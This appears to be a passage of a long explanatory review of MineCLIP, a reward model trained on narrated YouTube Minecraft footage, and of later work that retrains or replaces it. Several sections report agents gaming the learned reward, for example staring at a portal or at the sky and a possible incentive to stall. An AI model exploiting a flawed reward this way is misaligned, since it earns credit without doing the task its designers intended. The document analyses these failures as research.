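| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
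| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The strongest evidence for MineCLIP's reward comes from milking and hunting cows. It raised the success rate for milking from zero to 64.5 percent. For hunting, it beat a hand-written reward that used the exact distance to the cow, which MineCLIP is not given.

Agents failed at all eight tasks when the team used OpenAI's original CLIP as the reward, without training it on the YouTube footage of Minecraft. One of those tasks was fighting spiders, where agents rewarded only for success had succeeded 47.8 percent of the time, so a misleading dense reward can be worse than no dense reward. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP's rewards were misleading because Minecraft's creatures look so unlike real ones.

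MineCLIP's reward also helped an agent learn a new phrase, "hunt a pig." After training on the 12 tasks, the agent succeeded at it 1.3 percent of the time, which rose to 46 percent after a short period of extra training on the reward. Agents that started from scratch with the same amount of practice never succeeded.

The team compared the MineCLIP and hand-written columns with a paired t-test (p = 0.40) and concluded that the two rewards are comparable. But a non-significant difference over eight tasks is weak evidence of equality. MineCLIP averaged 37.2 percent and the hand-written rewards averaged 44.6 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the same figures, runs from 27 points worse to 12 points better for MineCLIP.

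Results with sheep were also poor, which the overall average does not show. Mistimed speech about shearing cannot fully explain this, because hunting sheep went just as badly, and it takes the same skills as hunting cows. A single agent had to learn all four animal tasks with cows, sheep and pigs nearby, and killing any animal ended a hunting episode. The agent may have always gone for the cow, which would make it good at hunting cows and bad at hunting sheep. The success rates alone cannot show whether this happened.

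### Same footage, different results

Some of the largest differences in these experiments were between rewards learned from the same narrated footage. Agents hunting cows succeeded 83.5 percent of the time with the version of MineCLIP that keeps the order of the frames, and 0 percent with the version that averages them. Agents fighting zombies did better with the averaging version, succeeding 72.3 percent of the time compared with 47.3 percent.

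How the score was converted to a reward mattered just as much. When Fan and colleagues used the probability $P$ of the task phrase as the reward, without subtracting the blind-guess value $1/N$, success fell from 83.5 percent to zero at hunting cows and from 64.5 percent to 8.6 percent at milking them.

The subtraction discards uncertain matches, and it may also have removed an incentive to stall. Without it, an agent scored against four phrases receives about 0.25 per step even when MineCLIP can't tell which phrase fits the video. At a discount factor of 0.99, that adds up to about 25 if the episode never ends. Killing a cow ends the episode and stops this reward, so a hunting agent might collect more by leaving the cow alone.

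The paper also describes one clear case of misbehaviour. In tasks with stationary targets, such as finding a portal, the agent learned to stare at the target without moving closer or interacting with it. This is a false positive, since the agent keeps receiving reward for looking at the portal when the task is to go through it. MineCLIP could have learned this association from players who talk about a portal while standing in front of it. However, a model that recognizes portals but not the act of entering them would cause the same behaviour, whatever its training text.

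Rewarding only increases in probability gave the agent a better signal for stationary targets. With animals, however, the same formula led to only 7.6 percent success at milking and zero at hunting cows. The team therefore had to choose a formula for each task, which lost some of the convenience of having a single reward function for any phrase.

In a later experiment, Fan and colleagues trained one agent on all 12 tasks by having it imitate successful episodes from earlier agents. It sheared sheep in 73.5 percent of episodes, compared with 12.1 percent before. The earlier agents must therefore have sheared enough sheep to provide examples, even though their own training had not taught them to do it reliably.

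The game determined which shearing episodes succeeded, so the new agent learned shearing from true outcomes instead of MineCLIP's scores. Its improvement is consistent with MineCLIP's reward bringing agents to the sheep but doing too little to reinforce shearing. This evidence is not conclusive, because the new agent also learned by a different method and from more tasks, and its success at hunting cows fell to 46.8 percent.

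### MineCLIP as both reward and judge

MineCLIP provided the whole reward for the four creative tasks and also determined which episodes counted as successes. By this measure, agents dug holes in 91.6 percent of episodes, laid carpet in 97.6 percent, found a portal in 37.4 percent and found an ocean in 33.4 percent.

To test whether MineCLIP could be used to identify successful episodes, Fan and colleagues asked people to collect 100 successful and 100 failed episodes of each task. They averaged MineCLIP's score over each episode, split the averages into a high and a low group, and counted the high group as successes. Agreement with the human labels, measured by F1, ranged from 97.4 to 100 out of 100.

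The agreement is excellent, but the examples are fairly easy, since a view full of water is strong evidence that an agent has found an ocean. An average over the whole episode also cannot show whether the score rises at the right moment. An agent that stares at a portal throughout might get a high average without ever entering it.

Training may also have led the agents to behaviour that MineCLIP scores too highly and that was rare or absent in the 200 labelled episodes. The success rates on the creative tasks are therefore much weaker evidence than those on tasks the game can check.

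Agreement was lower on more complex activities. The team labelled 50 YouTube segments for each of five other tasks and tested MineCLIP on these segments and a set of negative examples.

| Activity | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ride a minecart | 95.9 |
| Build a fence | 91.4 |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0 |
| Build a farm | 78.7 |
| Build a house | 63.7 |

If there were as many negative examples as positive ones, a classifier that always answered "yes" would score 66.7. That is slightly better than MineCLIP did at recognizing someone building a house, even though it was tested on YouTube videos like the ones it was trained on.

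On tasks where the game could check success, the agent also received a bonus for succeeding, so MineCLIP only had to guide it close enough to succeed occasionally. The bonus could then reinforce the right action. None of these experiments used MineCLIP as the only reward and then checked the agent's success with the game.

### LiFT removes the success reward

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2023) came closer to that test in *LiFT*. They gave their agent no reward for true success, but evaluated it afterwards against the game's own success criteria.

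LiFT trains an agent without human instructions or hand-written rewards:

1. A language model, Vicuna-13B, receives a list of what is nearby and what the agent is holding, and proposes a task. For a cow and a bucket, it might propose "milk a cow".
2. The agent attempts the task. Its policy starts as VPT, a model that learned to play Minecraft by imitating people in about 70,000 hours of video.
3. MineCLIP scores the last few frames against the proposed phrase, and the agent trains on a filtered version of that score.

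The researchers placed a possible target five to eight blocks ahead of the agent, which made exploration fairly easy. They then tested the agent on eight basic tasks, including milking, shearing, collecting logs and fighting a zombie.

| Agent | Rounds of training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VPT without further training | 0 | 0.19 |
| LiFT | 300 | 0.50 |
| LiFT with tasks written by people | 300 | 0.49 |
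| LiFT, shorter run | 100 | 0.42 |
| The same, without the reward filter | 100 | 0.33 |
| The same, with a softmax reward | 100 | 0.35 |
| The same, from a random starting policy | 100 | 0.00 |

The rise from 0.19 to 0.50 is good evidence that MineCLIP's score contains useful information about these tasks. Extra training alone does not explain it, because agents trained for just as long to seek out varied scenes did slightly worse than VPT. Agents trained on the unfiltered score still reached 0.33.

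Better instructions would probably not have helped. Some of the language model's instructions, such as "water the cow/sheep", made little sense, but instructions written by people led to almost the same result. Nam and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the quality of the reward.

The agent with a random starting policy never succeeded, whereas the agents that Fan and colleagues trained without VPT learned several tasks. Those agents were rewarded for true success, had a store of successful episodes to imitate, and chose from only 89 actions. Without that help, MineCLIP's score may be too imprecise to train an agent from scratch. VPT already walks up to things and uses tools as people do, so the score mainly had to strengthen existing behaviour.

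The softmax result is probably weak evidence about softmax rewards in general. For each task, Nam and colleagues used the other instructions in the training batch as competing phrases. The language model's proposals included "shear a sheep", "shear sheep" and "Shear the sheep", so the right phrase sometimes competed with its own paraphrases. The team leaves a more careful choice of competing phrases to future work.

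### When the score peaks

Nam and colleagues also plotted MineCLIP's reward over time for two successful demonstrations. The reward was generally high for behaviour related to the instruction, but often not highest at the moment that determined success. In one demonstration, most of the reward went to a subtask, and they report that agents struggled to learn the full behaviour from that reward.

They suspect the narration because, they write, people in many YouTube videos explain an action long after it has happened. Such a delay would teach MineCLIP to match the words to whatever comes after the action. This is a conjecture, since they didn't measure the delays or train a model on better-timed speech.

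They also propose that contrastive training itself is unsuited to judging fine movements because it ignores the exact moment of success. They cite similar observations for R3M, a vision model for robots that learned from Ego4D's purpose-made descriptions. If R3M's scores are also imprecise, YouTube commentary cannot be the only cause.

These explanations predict different reward curves. If speech usually comes late, the reward for shearing should peak after the sheep has been shorn. If players usually announce what they are about to do, the reward should peak during the approach. If the model mainly recognizes objects, the reward should stay fairly level while the sheep is in view. MineCLIP's short window during play could also produce a level curve.

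Two curves are too few to choose between these possibilities. Researchers could average the reward over many successful episodes, aligned at the moment the game records the wool. They could then train a second model on the same footage with corrected speech times and check whether the peak moves.

### A reward that does not rise on the way to the target

In *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had much less success with MineCLIP's reward. They trained the agent from the MineDojo paper separately to collect logs, hunt cows and hunt sheep in open plains. That agent succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of episodes, while their own agent, which learned by imitating successful episodes, succeeded in 50 to 60 percent.

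They attribute the failure to a dense reward that does not reliably increase as the agent approaches its target. An agent may therefore receive no more reward for walking towards a cow than for walking away, so it cannot learn which direction is better.

The 83.5 percent for hunting cows in the original experiments contrasts sharply with this result, but the conditions differed. Fan and colleagues placed the animals near the agent, whereas Cai and colleagues note that targets on the plains are farther away and take more exploration to find. MineCLIP's score may be useful when a cow fills much of the screen but useless when the cow occupies only a few pixels. When no cow is in view, the score doesn't indicate where to look.

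Small targets would be difficult for many vision models, with or without narration. Narration could add to the difficulty if players also talk about cows when none are visible, because distance would then have less effect on how well the word matches the picture. Cai and colleagues offer the inconsistent reward as an explanation of their result but do not investigate why it was inconsistent. They were also comparing an older method with their own, and a different training set-up might have done better.

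### How a filter hides errors in the reward

LiFT's filter comes from DECKARD, the agent in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* that receives MineCLIP's reward only at a new maximum for the episode. The filter averages MineCLIP's score over the last 50 steps, subtracts a floor of 21, and multiplies the result by 0.005. If $m_t$ is the average at step $t$, the reward at a new maximum is

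$$r_t = 0.005\,\max(m_t - 21,\ 0)$$

The scores appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100, so a floor of 21 corresponds to a similarity of 0.21.

The following trace uses invented averages and counts one step for each row.

| What happens | Average score | Reward from the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks at grass and sky | 20 | 0 |
| A sheep appears in the distance | 23 | 0.010 |
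| The agent reaches the sheep | 27 | 0.030 |
| The agent circles the sheep | 26 | 0 |
| The agent shears the sheep | 26 | 0 |
| Another sheep falls into lava | 29 | 0.040 |

The floor removes the small reward for irrelevant scenery, and averaging removes flicker. Without the new-maximum rule, an agent circling for 100 steps at a score of 26 would collect a reward of 2.5, more than DECKARD's separate reward of 1 for the wool.

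The last two rows show errors that remain. Shearing earns nothing because the score has already peaked, and LiFT, unlike DECKARD, has no reward from the game to make up for this. The lava scene still earns the most because the filter does not check whether a new maximum comes from the right behaviour.

Averaging can also weaken a correct signal. If using the shears raises the score by 5 for the 16 steps in which the action is inside MineCLIP's window, the 50-step average rises by only 1.6, which may not be enough for a new maximum. The floor can also cause false negatives. An agent that performs the task in an unusual setting gets no reward if its score stays below 21.

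At each new maximum, the filter rewards the full amount above the floor, not just the increase. If the average rises from 21 to 26 in ten equal steps, the agent collects about 0.14, but if the same rise takes 50 equal steps, it collects about 0.64. The formula therefore rewards creeping up on a sheep more than walking straight to it. Neither paper reports agents doing this, perhaps because both agents start from VPT and are penalised for moving too far from its behaviour.

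LiFT's success rate was 0.42 with the filter and 0.33 without it, so the filter is worth using. The higher rate does not mean that MineCLIP's score became more accurate, because the filter can help an agent succeed by blocking one way of exploiting an error without correcting the error. To find out how well MineCLIP matches words to behaviour, researchers need to examine the unfiltered scores as well as the agent's success.

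### Speech as an instruction

Narrated footage can also train an agent without any reward model. One version of VPT, fine-tuned on about 17,000 hours of closed-captioned Minecraft video, learned to imitate the players' actions while receiving a summary of what they were saying.

The developers cut the videos into 30-second chunks and paired every frame in a chunk with the same text, which contained all the captions from those 30 seconds plus the lines just before and after. This makes timing offsets of several seconds fairly harmless. A remark such as "let's go chop some trees" is even more useful before the action than during it, because the model has to learn what a player does after forming that intention.

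The developers then gave the model sentences such as "I'm going to collect seeds" and ran 1,000 five-minute episodes for each. The model collected more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentence named them, and travelled farther when told to explore or find water. Despite its flaws, the narration therefore contained enough information to influence behaviour.

The influence was weak, however. The model did not reliably follow instructions to gather flowers or hunt animals, and an instruction to build a house had no convincing effect. When it had the materials for a stone pickaxe but was asked to craft a wooden one, it often made the stone one anyway, as most players would. Off-topic speech could explain why the text had so little effect, but so could the strong habits the model had already learned from other players.

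STEVE-1 also starts from VPT, but it uses MineCLIP to describe goals. Lifshitz and colleagues picked later moments from recordings of play and used MineCLIP to turn the 16 frames at each moment into a list of numbers. They then trained the policy to predict the actions that led to each moment, given its list as the goal. This step uses no words, since the recordings already include those actions.

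A small second model translates written instructions into such visual goals. To train it, the team spent a few hours matching about 2,000 instructions to short clips by hand. They added 8,000 instructions from a language model and used MineCLIP to find matching clips. Computing for the whole project cost about 60 dollars.

STEVE-1 collected 3.3 times as much dirt, 4.4 times as much wood and 8.1 times as many seeds as the VPT model trained on captions, in episodes half as long. STEVE-1 used a few thousand clean labels instead of 17,000 hours of speech, but another difference between the models could account for much of the gap.

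STEVE-1 uses a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, it computes its preferences among actions with the goal, $f_{\text{goal}}$, and without it, $f_{\text{none}}$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$f = (1+\lambda)\,f_{\text{goal}} - \lambda\,f_{\text{none}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the agent follow the goal more closely and its usual behavior less. Lifshitz and colleagues report that guidance increased the wood collected 15-fold and the dirt collected 7.5-fold. Both factors are larger than STEVE-1's advantage over the caption-trained model, which did not use guidance. A fairer comparison would add guidance to that model too.

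The wording of the instruction also mattered. STEVE-1 collected 9.2 pieces of dirt on average when told to "get dirt", and 26.7 when the prompt repeated the request in five different ways. Lifshitz and colleagues compare this to the way detailed prompts improve the output of image generators. The improvement may also reflect MineCLIP's training on longer texts, in which case a phrase as short as "shear a sheep" could weaken the reward too.

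STEVE-1 sometimes confused "dig" with "dirt", and "swim" with "underwater". The goals in each pair look alike and often occur together, so MineCLIP may not separate them well. But the team found this confusion by using MineCLIP to compare the agent's play with the goals, so some of it may come from the measurement rather than the agent.

### Game agents since 2025

More recent agents get their language and rewards in other ways. *SIMA 2* (2025) presents an agent for many 3D games. Google's general-purpose model Gemini sets tasks that the agent can probably achieve from its current position and scores the attempts, and the agent trains on this scored experience. The paper calls Gemini a "universal reward function", which is much the same role that Fan and colleagues intended for MineCLIP, but Gemini, unlike MineCLIP, was not built specifically to match game footage with commentary.

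Replacing MineCLIP with Gemini removes the direct dependence on YouTube speech, but the reward can still be wrong. Gemini could give a high score to an attempt that looks right but fails, just as MineCLIP rewarded an agent for staring at a portal. It would also be useful to compare Gemini's scores with the game's own record of success, especially for agents that have trained on those scores for a long time.

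Game researchers still use recorded speech. For *Game-TARS* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team asked annotators to think aloud while playing games, commenting on key moments at least three times a minute. The system recorded the screen, the voice, and every key press and mouse movement. A language model cleaned the transcripts, and the team moved each comment to the later action it fitted best. This produced 127 billion tokens of training data from 500 games.

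The agent learns to produce thoughts like those the annotators spoke aloud, along with its actions, so the speech serves as an example of reasoning rather than as a reward. The annotators had no audience to entertain, which should have removed most greetings and performance. Timing was still a problem because some players stopped playing while they talked. Much of the recorded reasoning therefore coincided with inaction, which made it harder for the model to learn how thoughts lead to actions.

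The team dealt with this in a later stage of training:

1. The model predicts each of the player's actions without producing a thought first.
2. Where the prediction is wrong, the model writes a possible thought and predicts the action again.
3. The team keeps the thought for training only if the new prediction matches what the player did.

This tests whether the words help to predict the action, instead of relying on when someone spoke. *Game-TARS* reports roughly twice the success rate of the previous best model on Minecraft tasks, but the agent also trained on many other kinds of data, so the result does not show how much the speech contributed.

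MineCLIP's builders could not have applied the same check directly, because YouTube videos do not include the player's key presses. They could have used a second model to estimate the actions from the video, as VPT's developers did, but the check would still only remove thoughts that fail to predict what the player does next. A thought that makes the agent kill a sheep with a clumsy swing would pass if the player made the same mistake.

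## Retraining the Minecraft reward model on cleaned footage

If poorly matched speech damages MineCLIP's reward, retraining the model on better-matched speech should improve it. To test this, Jiang and colleagues built a cleaner training set from the MineDojo videos and trained MineCLIP's architecture on it. They then trained agents with the new reward and with the official model that Fan and colleagues released. No other study comes as close to directly testing whether flaws in the narration affect an agent's behaviour.

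This work has two versions. In the first, *CLIP4MC*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2023) used a simpler filter and added a network for recognizing motion. In the second, published at a computer vision conference in 2024, Jiang and colleagues dropped that network, cleaned the data more thoroughly, and kept the name CLIP4MC for their best reward model. The results below come from the 2024 version unless noted otherwise.

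### How they cleaned the footage

1. They replaced YouTube's captions with transcripts from Whisper, a speech recognizer, so that time stamps no longer overlapped. A second program added punctuation, which gave whole sentences of 10 to 35 words.
2. They kept sentences that contained words from MineDojo's list of creatures, blocks and items, and cut a 16-second clip centred on the middle of each text.
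3. They divided each clip into three segments, so that the frames within a segment were as alike as possible, and kept the segment that best matched the text. This separates the felling of a tree from the inventory screen that follows it.
4. They measured how well each clip matched its text overall.
5. They estimated how large the named object appeared in each frame and added up the sizes.

The official MineCLIP did the scoring in the last three steps. To measure size, Jiang and colleagues altered it to score each small patch of the picture separately. They kept the patches where the named object scored higher than every other keyword and drew a box around the largest connected group.

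They kept 640,000 of the 1.28 million pairs. They gave priority to size, first including pairs in which the altered model could find the named object and then filling any remaining places with pairs that had a good overall match. Fan and colleagues had also used 640,000 pairs, so the number of pairs can't explain a difference between the models.

The size filter should work well against off-topic speech. If a player talks about last week's sheep farm while digging a tunnel, no sheep is in view and the pair ranks low. The filter is much less effective against timing errors. A sentence about shearing passes if a sheep appears large on screen, whether the player is using the shears, looking for them or walking off with the wool. Choosing one segment out of three can correct an offset of a few seconds, but no step searches for the action outside the original 16 seconds. Performative narration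 also passes, since a sheep wandering into lava can fill the screen too.

### Eight tasks and four seeds

Jiang and colleagues trained agents on eight tasks, one task at a time, for a million steps each, and repeated every run with four random seeds. The table gives success rates in percent, followed by the standard error, a measure of how much an average over four runs typically varies.

| Task | Official model | Same model, cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
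|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.1 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 84.5 ± 2.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 73.2 ± 1.8 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 74.6 ± 2.1 |
| Fight a spider | 82.7 ± 2.5 | 75.4 ± 10.1 | 85.8 ± 0.9 |
| Fight a zombie | 57.4 ± 3.7 | 63.6 ± 8.7 | 70.4 ± 8.3 |
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 ± 11.1 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 39.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 ± 16.7 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 45.9 ± 7.2 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 30.6 ± 8.4 |
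| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 26.1 ± 3.5 |

Cleaning made almost no difference to milking and shearing, and any difference in fighting was indistinguishable from noise. Jiang and colleagues explain that these tasks are so easy that the official reward had already reached its ceiling. Fighting is easier than hunting because spiders and zombies come to the agent, while farm animals run away after the first blow and the agent has to chase them to strike again.

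The reward formula also limits how much the learned score can influence the agent. The agent received 100 for success and, at each step, one tenth of the learned reward, which is always below 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learned part can never add up to more than 10, even in an endless episode. Once an agent can finish a task within about 230 steps, finishing is worth more than the learned part could ever add. The learned reward therefore matters mainly before the first few successes, and it matters most on tasks where an agent rarely succeeds by luck.

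All four hunting results favour the cleaned data, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. The gain for chickens is 15.3 points with a standard error of 10.6, and chance alone often produces gaps of that size. Four runs would give an average of 11.6 with a standard error of 11.1 if one succeeded 45 percent of the time and the others almost never did. The cleaned data may therefore have changed how many runs learned to hunt at all, but four runs are too few to measure that.

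Averaged over the four hunting tasks, agents succeeded 10 percent of the time with the official reward model, 20 percent with the model retrained on cleaned data, and 36 percent with CLIP4MC. If the errors on the tasks are independent, the cleaned-data model's lead over the official model is 1.2 times its standard error, and CLIP4MC's lead over the official model is more than four times its standard error. CLIP4MC's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not come only from the cleaner data, because CLIP4MC also changes the training labels.

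### The agent that looked at the sky

When Jiang and colleagues trained an agent to hunt chickens with the official reward model, the agent tended to keep looking at the sky. They infer that the model scores the sky highly for this task, and they regard this as a practical example of the misalignment between speech and video. Agents trained with the reward model from cleaned data behaved more promisingly.

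Narration could well produce such an error. If players often mention chickens while the screen shows open sky, contrastive training raises the score that sky receives for "chicken", and an agent can earn that score by tilting the camera. But Jiang and colleagues did not test this cause separately, and at least two others could have the same effect. The softmax can give a high reward to a view that fits none of the phrases. A chicken is also small on the screen, so finding one may raise the score too little to outweigh an error elsewhere.

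The reward may not have caused the agent to look at the sky. The camera moves in steps of 30 degrees, so three upward moves take the view from the horizon to straight overhead. A policy that has learned nothing useful could get stuck looking up.

These explanations are easy to separate in principle. Researchers could use both models to score footage of the sky against the chicken phrase, then search the training pairs for clips of sky whose text mentions chickens. The search is impossible for the official model because its exact training pairs are not public. But anyone could search a fresh random sample from the same videos, then train one model on the whole sample and another on the sample without the suspicious pairs.

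### Randomly sampled clips as a comparison

Jiang and colleagues trained two more models with MineCLIP's architecture. They trained one on 640,000 clips drawn at random from the list the MineDojo team released, and the other on data that had gone through every cleaning step except the size filter. The table gives the agents' success rates halfway through training and at the end.

| Training data | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
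|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 65.1 → 81.7 | 21.7 → 68.5 | 1.0 → 4.0 |
| Cleaned, no size filter | 71.3 → 80.7 | 53.8 → 73.6 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Fully cleaned | 73.1 → 84.4 | 47.5 → 71.6 | 15.6 → 17.3 |
| Official model | 69.8 → 84.1 | 47.0 → 73.2 | 2.7 → 11.6 |

Cleaning had the clearest effect on shearing. Halfway through training, the success rate was 21.7 percent with the random sample and 53.8 percent with cleaned data that had not gone through the size filter. That gap is more than four times its standard error. By the end of training it had shrunk to five points, so cleaner data mainly helped the agents learn sooner. Hunting results again vary too much to rank the models, since the final success rate without the size filter was 12.1 percent with a standard error of 12.0.

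Fan and colleagues also sampled the official model's clips from the uncleaned collection, yet at the halfway point the model gave 47.0 percent success at shearing, about the same as the fully cleaned data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that misalignment in the collection makes the official model hard to reproduce. Two samples of the same noisy footage may then give quite different rewards, which would be expected if chance mismatches become fixed errors once training ends. Luck could also have contributed to the official result, which has a standard error of 13.5.

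The random sample is the better baseline for testing the effect of cleaning, because the same team trained on it. But the transcripts, the choice of segment and the overall match all changed at once between that sample and the data without the size filter.

Ding and colleagues had come closer to isolating the overall match by training the same architectures with and without that filter and leaving the transcripts unchanged. MineCLIP's architecture ranked the right match first 12.2 percent of the time with the filter and 10.4 percent without it. They report that models trained without it failed as rewards on most tasks. In the 2024 experiments, however, agents learned to milk and shear using a reward model trained on randomly sampled clips. The two teams overlap and used the same videos, so the difference probably comes from how they trained the agents.

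### Better retrieval without better hunting

Jiang and colleagues also tested retrieval on 4,096 pairs held out of training. Given a text, the model trained without the size filter ranked the right clip first 14.1 percent of the time, compared with 13.1 percent for the model trained on the fully cleaned data and 11.6 percent for the one trained on the random sample. Random guessing would be right 0.02 percent of the time. But for hunting cows, the fully cleaned data led to better agents, at least on average.

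The overall filter keeps any clip that fits its text, including views of castles, menus and landscapes. The size filter favours clips with one large, nameable object, which makes the training data less varied and less like the test pairs. That should hurt retrieval, but it should help a hunting agent because the model more often learns the word "cow" from footage in which a cow fills the view.

Retrieval also doesn't test what the hunting task requires, because few of the 4,096 clips differ only in how near a cow is. A model can even score higher by using cues that mislead an agent. For example, if people usually talk about chickens under a blue sky, a model can use the sky to help find the matching text.

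Still, the split between retrieval and reward quality rests on small differences. In shearing, the model with the best retrieval also produced slightly better agents than the model trained on fully cleaned data. In hunting, the fully cleaned data led by 15.6 to 0.7 percent halfway through training, but only by 17.3 to 12.1 percent at the end. Jiang and colleagues also chose which saved copies of their models to test by different rules, using retrieval scores for the retrieval test and agents' success for the reward test, so the copies they compared may come from different points in training. Ding and colleagues saw a similar split in 2023, when their best reward model was not the one that most often ranked the right match first.

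### Lowering the score of distant targets

CLIP4MC keeps the architecture and the cleaned data but adds the label change mentioned earlier, swapping some matching clips for random ones when the named object looks small. The probability of a swap is

$$P_{\text{swap}} = P_{\max}\,\max\!\left(1 - \frac{H_b W_b}{\tau H W},\ 0\right)$$

where $H_b W_b$ is the area of the box around the object and $HW$ the area of the picture. Jiang and colleagues set $P_{\max}$ to 0.5 and the threshold $\tau$ to 0.02, so swaps stop once the object covers 2 percent of the picture.

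The picture measures 160 by 256 pixels, and the model divides it into 160 patches of 16 by 16. A box that covers exactly one patch takes up 1/160 of the picture, or 0.625 percent, so the swap probability is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.00625/0.02) = 0.34$. For two patches it is 0.19, for three 0.03, and for four or more it is zero. The swaps therefore separate distant or missing objects from everything else, but they don't help distinguish a cow a few steps away from one within reach.

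Jiang and colleagues collected 5,000 steps of cow hunting and compared each model's reward with the logarithm of the cow's apparent size, adjusted to avoid extreme values. The correlation was 0.81 for CLIP4MC, 0.66 for the model trained on cleaned data and 0.62 for the official one. Cleaning alone raised the correlation only slightly, while swapping the labels raised it much more. That fits the agents' results, where swapping also improved hunting more than cleaning did.

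A modified version of the official MineCLIP measured the sizes both here and for the training labels. The correlation of 0.81 therefore shows that CLIP4MC learned the pattern in those labels, but it doesn't establish whether the agent was actually closer to the cow.

### Is apparent size a new misspecification?

The reward is misspecified by definition, since the designer wants the agent to kill the cow but the reward rises with the cow's size on the screen. An agent could collect it by standing close to the cow and doing nothing. Worse, a cow runs away when the agent hits it, so it looks smaller and the size-based part of the reward falls right after the correct action. The bonus of 100 for the kill makes up for this, but only in tasks whose success the game can check.

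*Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024) shows that a target's apparent size can be a useful reward signal but can also mislead. Jiang and Lu used the official MineCLIP, without retraining it, to mark the patches where the target appears. They then rewarded the agent according to how many patches the target filled, with more weight for the centre of the view. Compared with the usual MineCLIP reward, this raised hunting success from 3.8 to 71.3 percent for cows and from zero to 29.5 percent for chickens.

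With twice as many animals around, agents hunting cows succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with the weight on the centre and 14.5 percent without it. Jiang and Lu explain that without the weight, an agent may keep two cows in view for a higher reward and approach neither. CLIP4MC's labels count only the largest connected group of patches, which may prevent this error.

Size is also no help in some tasks, such as digging a hole, because the hole can't be measured until the agent has dug it. Jiang and colleagues kept half of the pairs intact even at the highest swap rate so that the model would still learn such activities. Their digging agent trained with CLIP4MC's reward scored lower than one trained with the official reward, though well above an agent acting at random. The scores came from the official model, so the comparison favoured the agent that had trained on it.

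The chicken result also helps explain the sky-gazing. The official weights were trained on uncleaned narration, yet they contain enough information to guide an agent to a chicken. In a small test on 24 objects in Minecraft screenshots, the patch method found 22, while a standard object detector found 14. The model had learned what the animals look like despite the mismatched speech. The sky-gazing must therefore come at least partly from how one score for the whole view combines the animal with everything around it.

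Jiang and Lu also had access to the true distances. The official reward tended to rise as the agent got closer to its target, and did so more reliably for chickens (a rank correlation with distance of −0.54) than for cows (−0.37). Yet no agent trained on this reward learned to hunt chickens. The correlation came from the play of agents that already knew how to approach their targets and so rarely stared at the sky.

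### What else differed between the models

The official MineCLIP filtered the data used to train the cleaned model, so the cleaned model can learn its errors. If the official model wrongly associates a scene with a word, the overall filter gives high scores to pairs that repeat the error. Agents trained with the cleaned model performed better, which is evidence that these errors did not cancel the benefit of cleaning, though they may have limited it. Filtering by hand, or with a model never trained on narration, would avoid this circularity.

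The transcripts changed too. Whisper gets more words right and times them better, so some of the benefit may come from fixing transcription errors rather than the speakers' own loose timing. Clip length may also have changed, because a third of a 16-second clip lasts only about five seconds. Shorter clips are closer to the fraction of a second that the model receives during play, so they might help even if the speech matched the video no better.

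Training also differed. Fan and colleagues made two passes through their data, while Jiang and colleagues made 20. For the main comparison, Jiang and colleagues used the saved copies of their own models that had produced the best agents, but they had no set of copies to choose from for the official model. Hunting results vary so much that picking the best of several copies can raise the average without any real improvement.

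The details of agent training had larger effects than any change to the footage. With the official reward, agents succeeded at hunting cows 83.5 percent of the time in Fan and colleagues' original experiments and 11.6 percent of the time in Jiang and colleagues'. Fan and colleagues trained one agent on several animal tasks, used the short phrase "hunt a cow", smoothed the agent's actions and let it imitate its own best episodes. Jiang and colleagues did none of this, and their phrase also mentioned the plains and a diamond sword.

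A later rerun in *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did not reproduce the high figure. With the official reward, agents succeeded 9 percent of the time at hunting cows and 20 percent at shearing. On all four Minecraft tasks, agents did better when rewarded only for true success. The paper tested just 15 episodes per task, so each figure is rough. It did not include CLIP4MC, so the cleaned data still lacks an independent check of this kind.

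Chen and colleagues also gave several models pairs of game images and asked which image was closer to the goal. MineCLIP was right 39 to 56 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 76 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using single images put MineCLIP at a disadvantage, because it normally receives 16 frames.

### An experiment that would isolate the speech

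Cleaning changes many things at once, by unknown amounts, so a better test would start from one set of clips and damage only the speech, by known amounts. Each version would be used to train a reward model, which would then be used to train agents. Han and colleagues distinguish unrelated speech, offsets and changes of order, and the experiment should vary these separately, along with performance. The last column gives the theory's predictions for "shear a sheep".

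| Change to the speech | Amount | Predicted effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Move every sentence later | 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds | It peaks after the shearing |
| Move every sentence earlier | The same | It peaks during the approach |
| Move each sentence earlier or later at random | The same on average | The peak flattens |
| Let neighbouring sentences trade places | 15, 30, 50 or 70 percent | It rises for steps before and after |
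| Replace sentences at random with ones from other videos | The same | Right and wrong behaviour score more alike |
| Replace sentences with talk of sheep in tunnels only | The same | Tunnels gain |
| Delete mentions of routine success but keep the failures | 50 or 90 percent | Failures gain on successes |

Small shifts may have no effect, because a 16-second clip still contains any action within eight seconds of its centre. The test should include shifts well beyond eight seconds and repeat some with shorter clips.

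YouTube footage already has offsets between narration and video, which complicates the baseline. If players usually speak late, moving their sentences earlier should improve the reward model, and the best shift would estimate the typical delay. For the last row of the table, researchers would need gameplay recordings with event logs.

The clips, number of training passes, competing phrases and reward formula should stay the same across versions, and the rule for choosing a saved model should not depend on how well the agents perform. Each version also needs several reward models. Four agents trained on one reward model all face the same chance errors, so their results can't show whether another model trained on equally damaged speech would make different ones.

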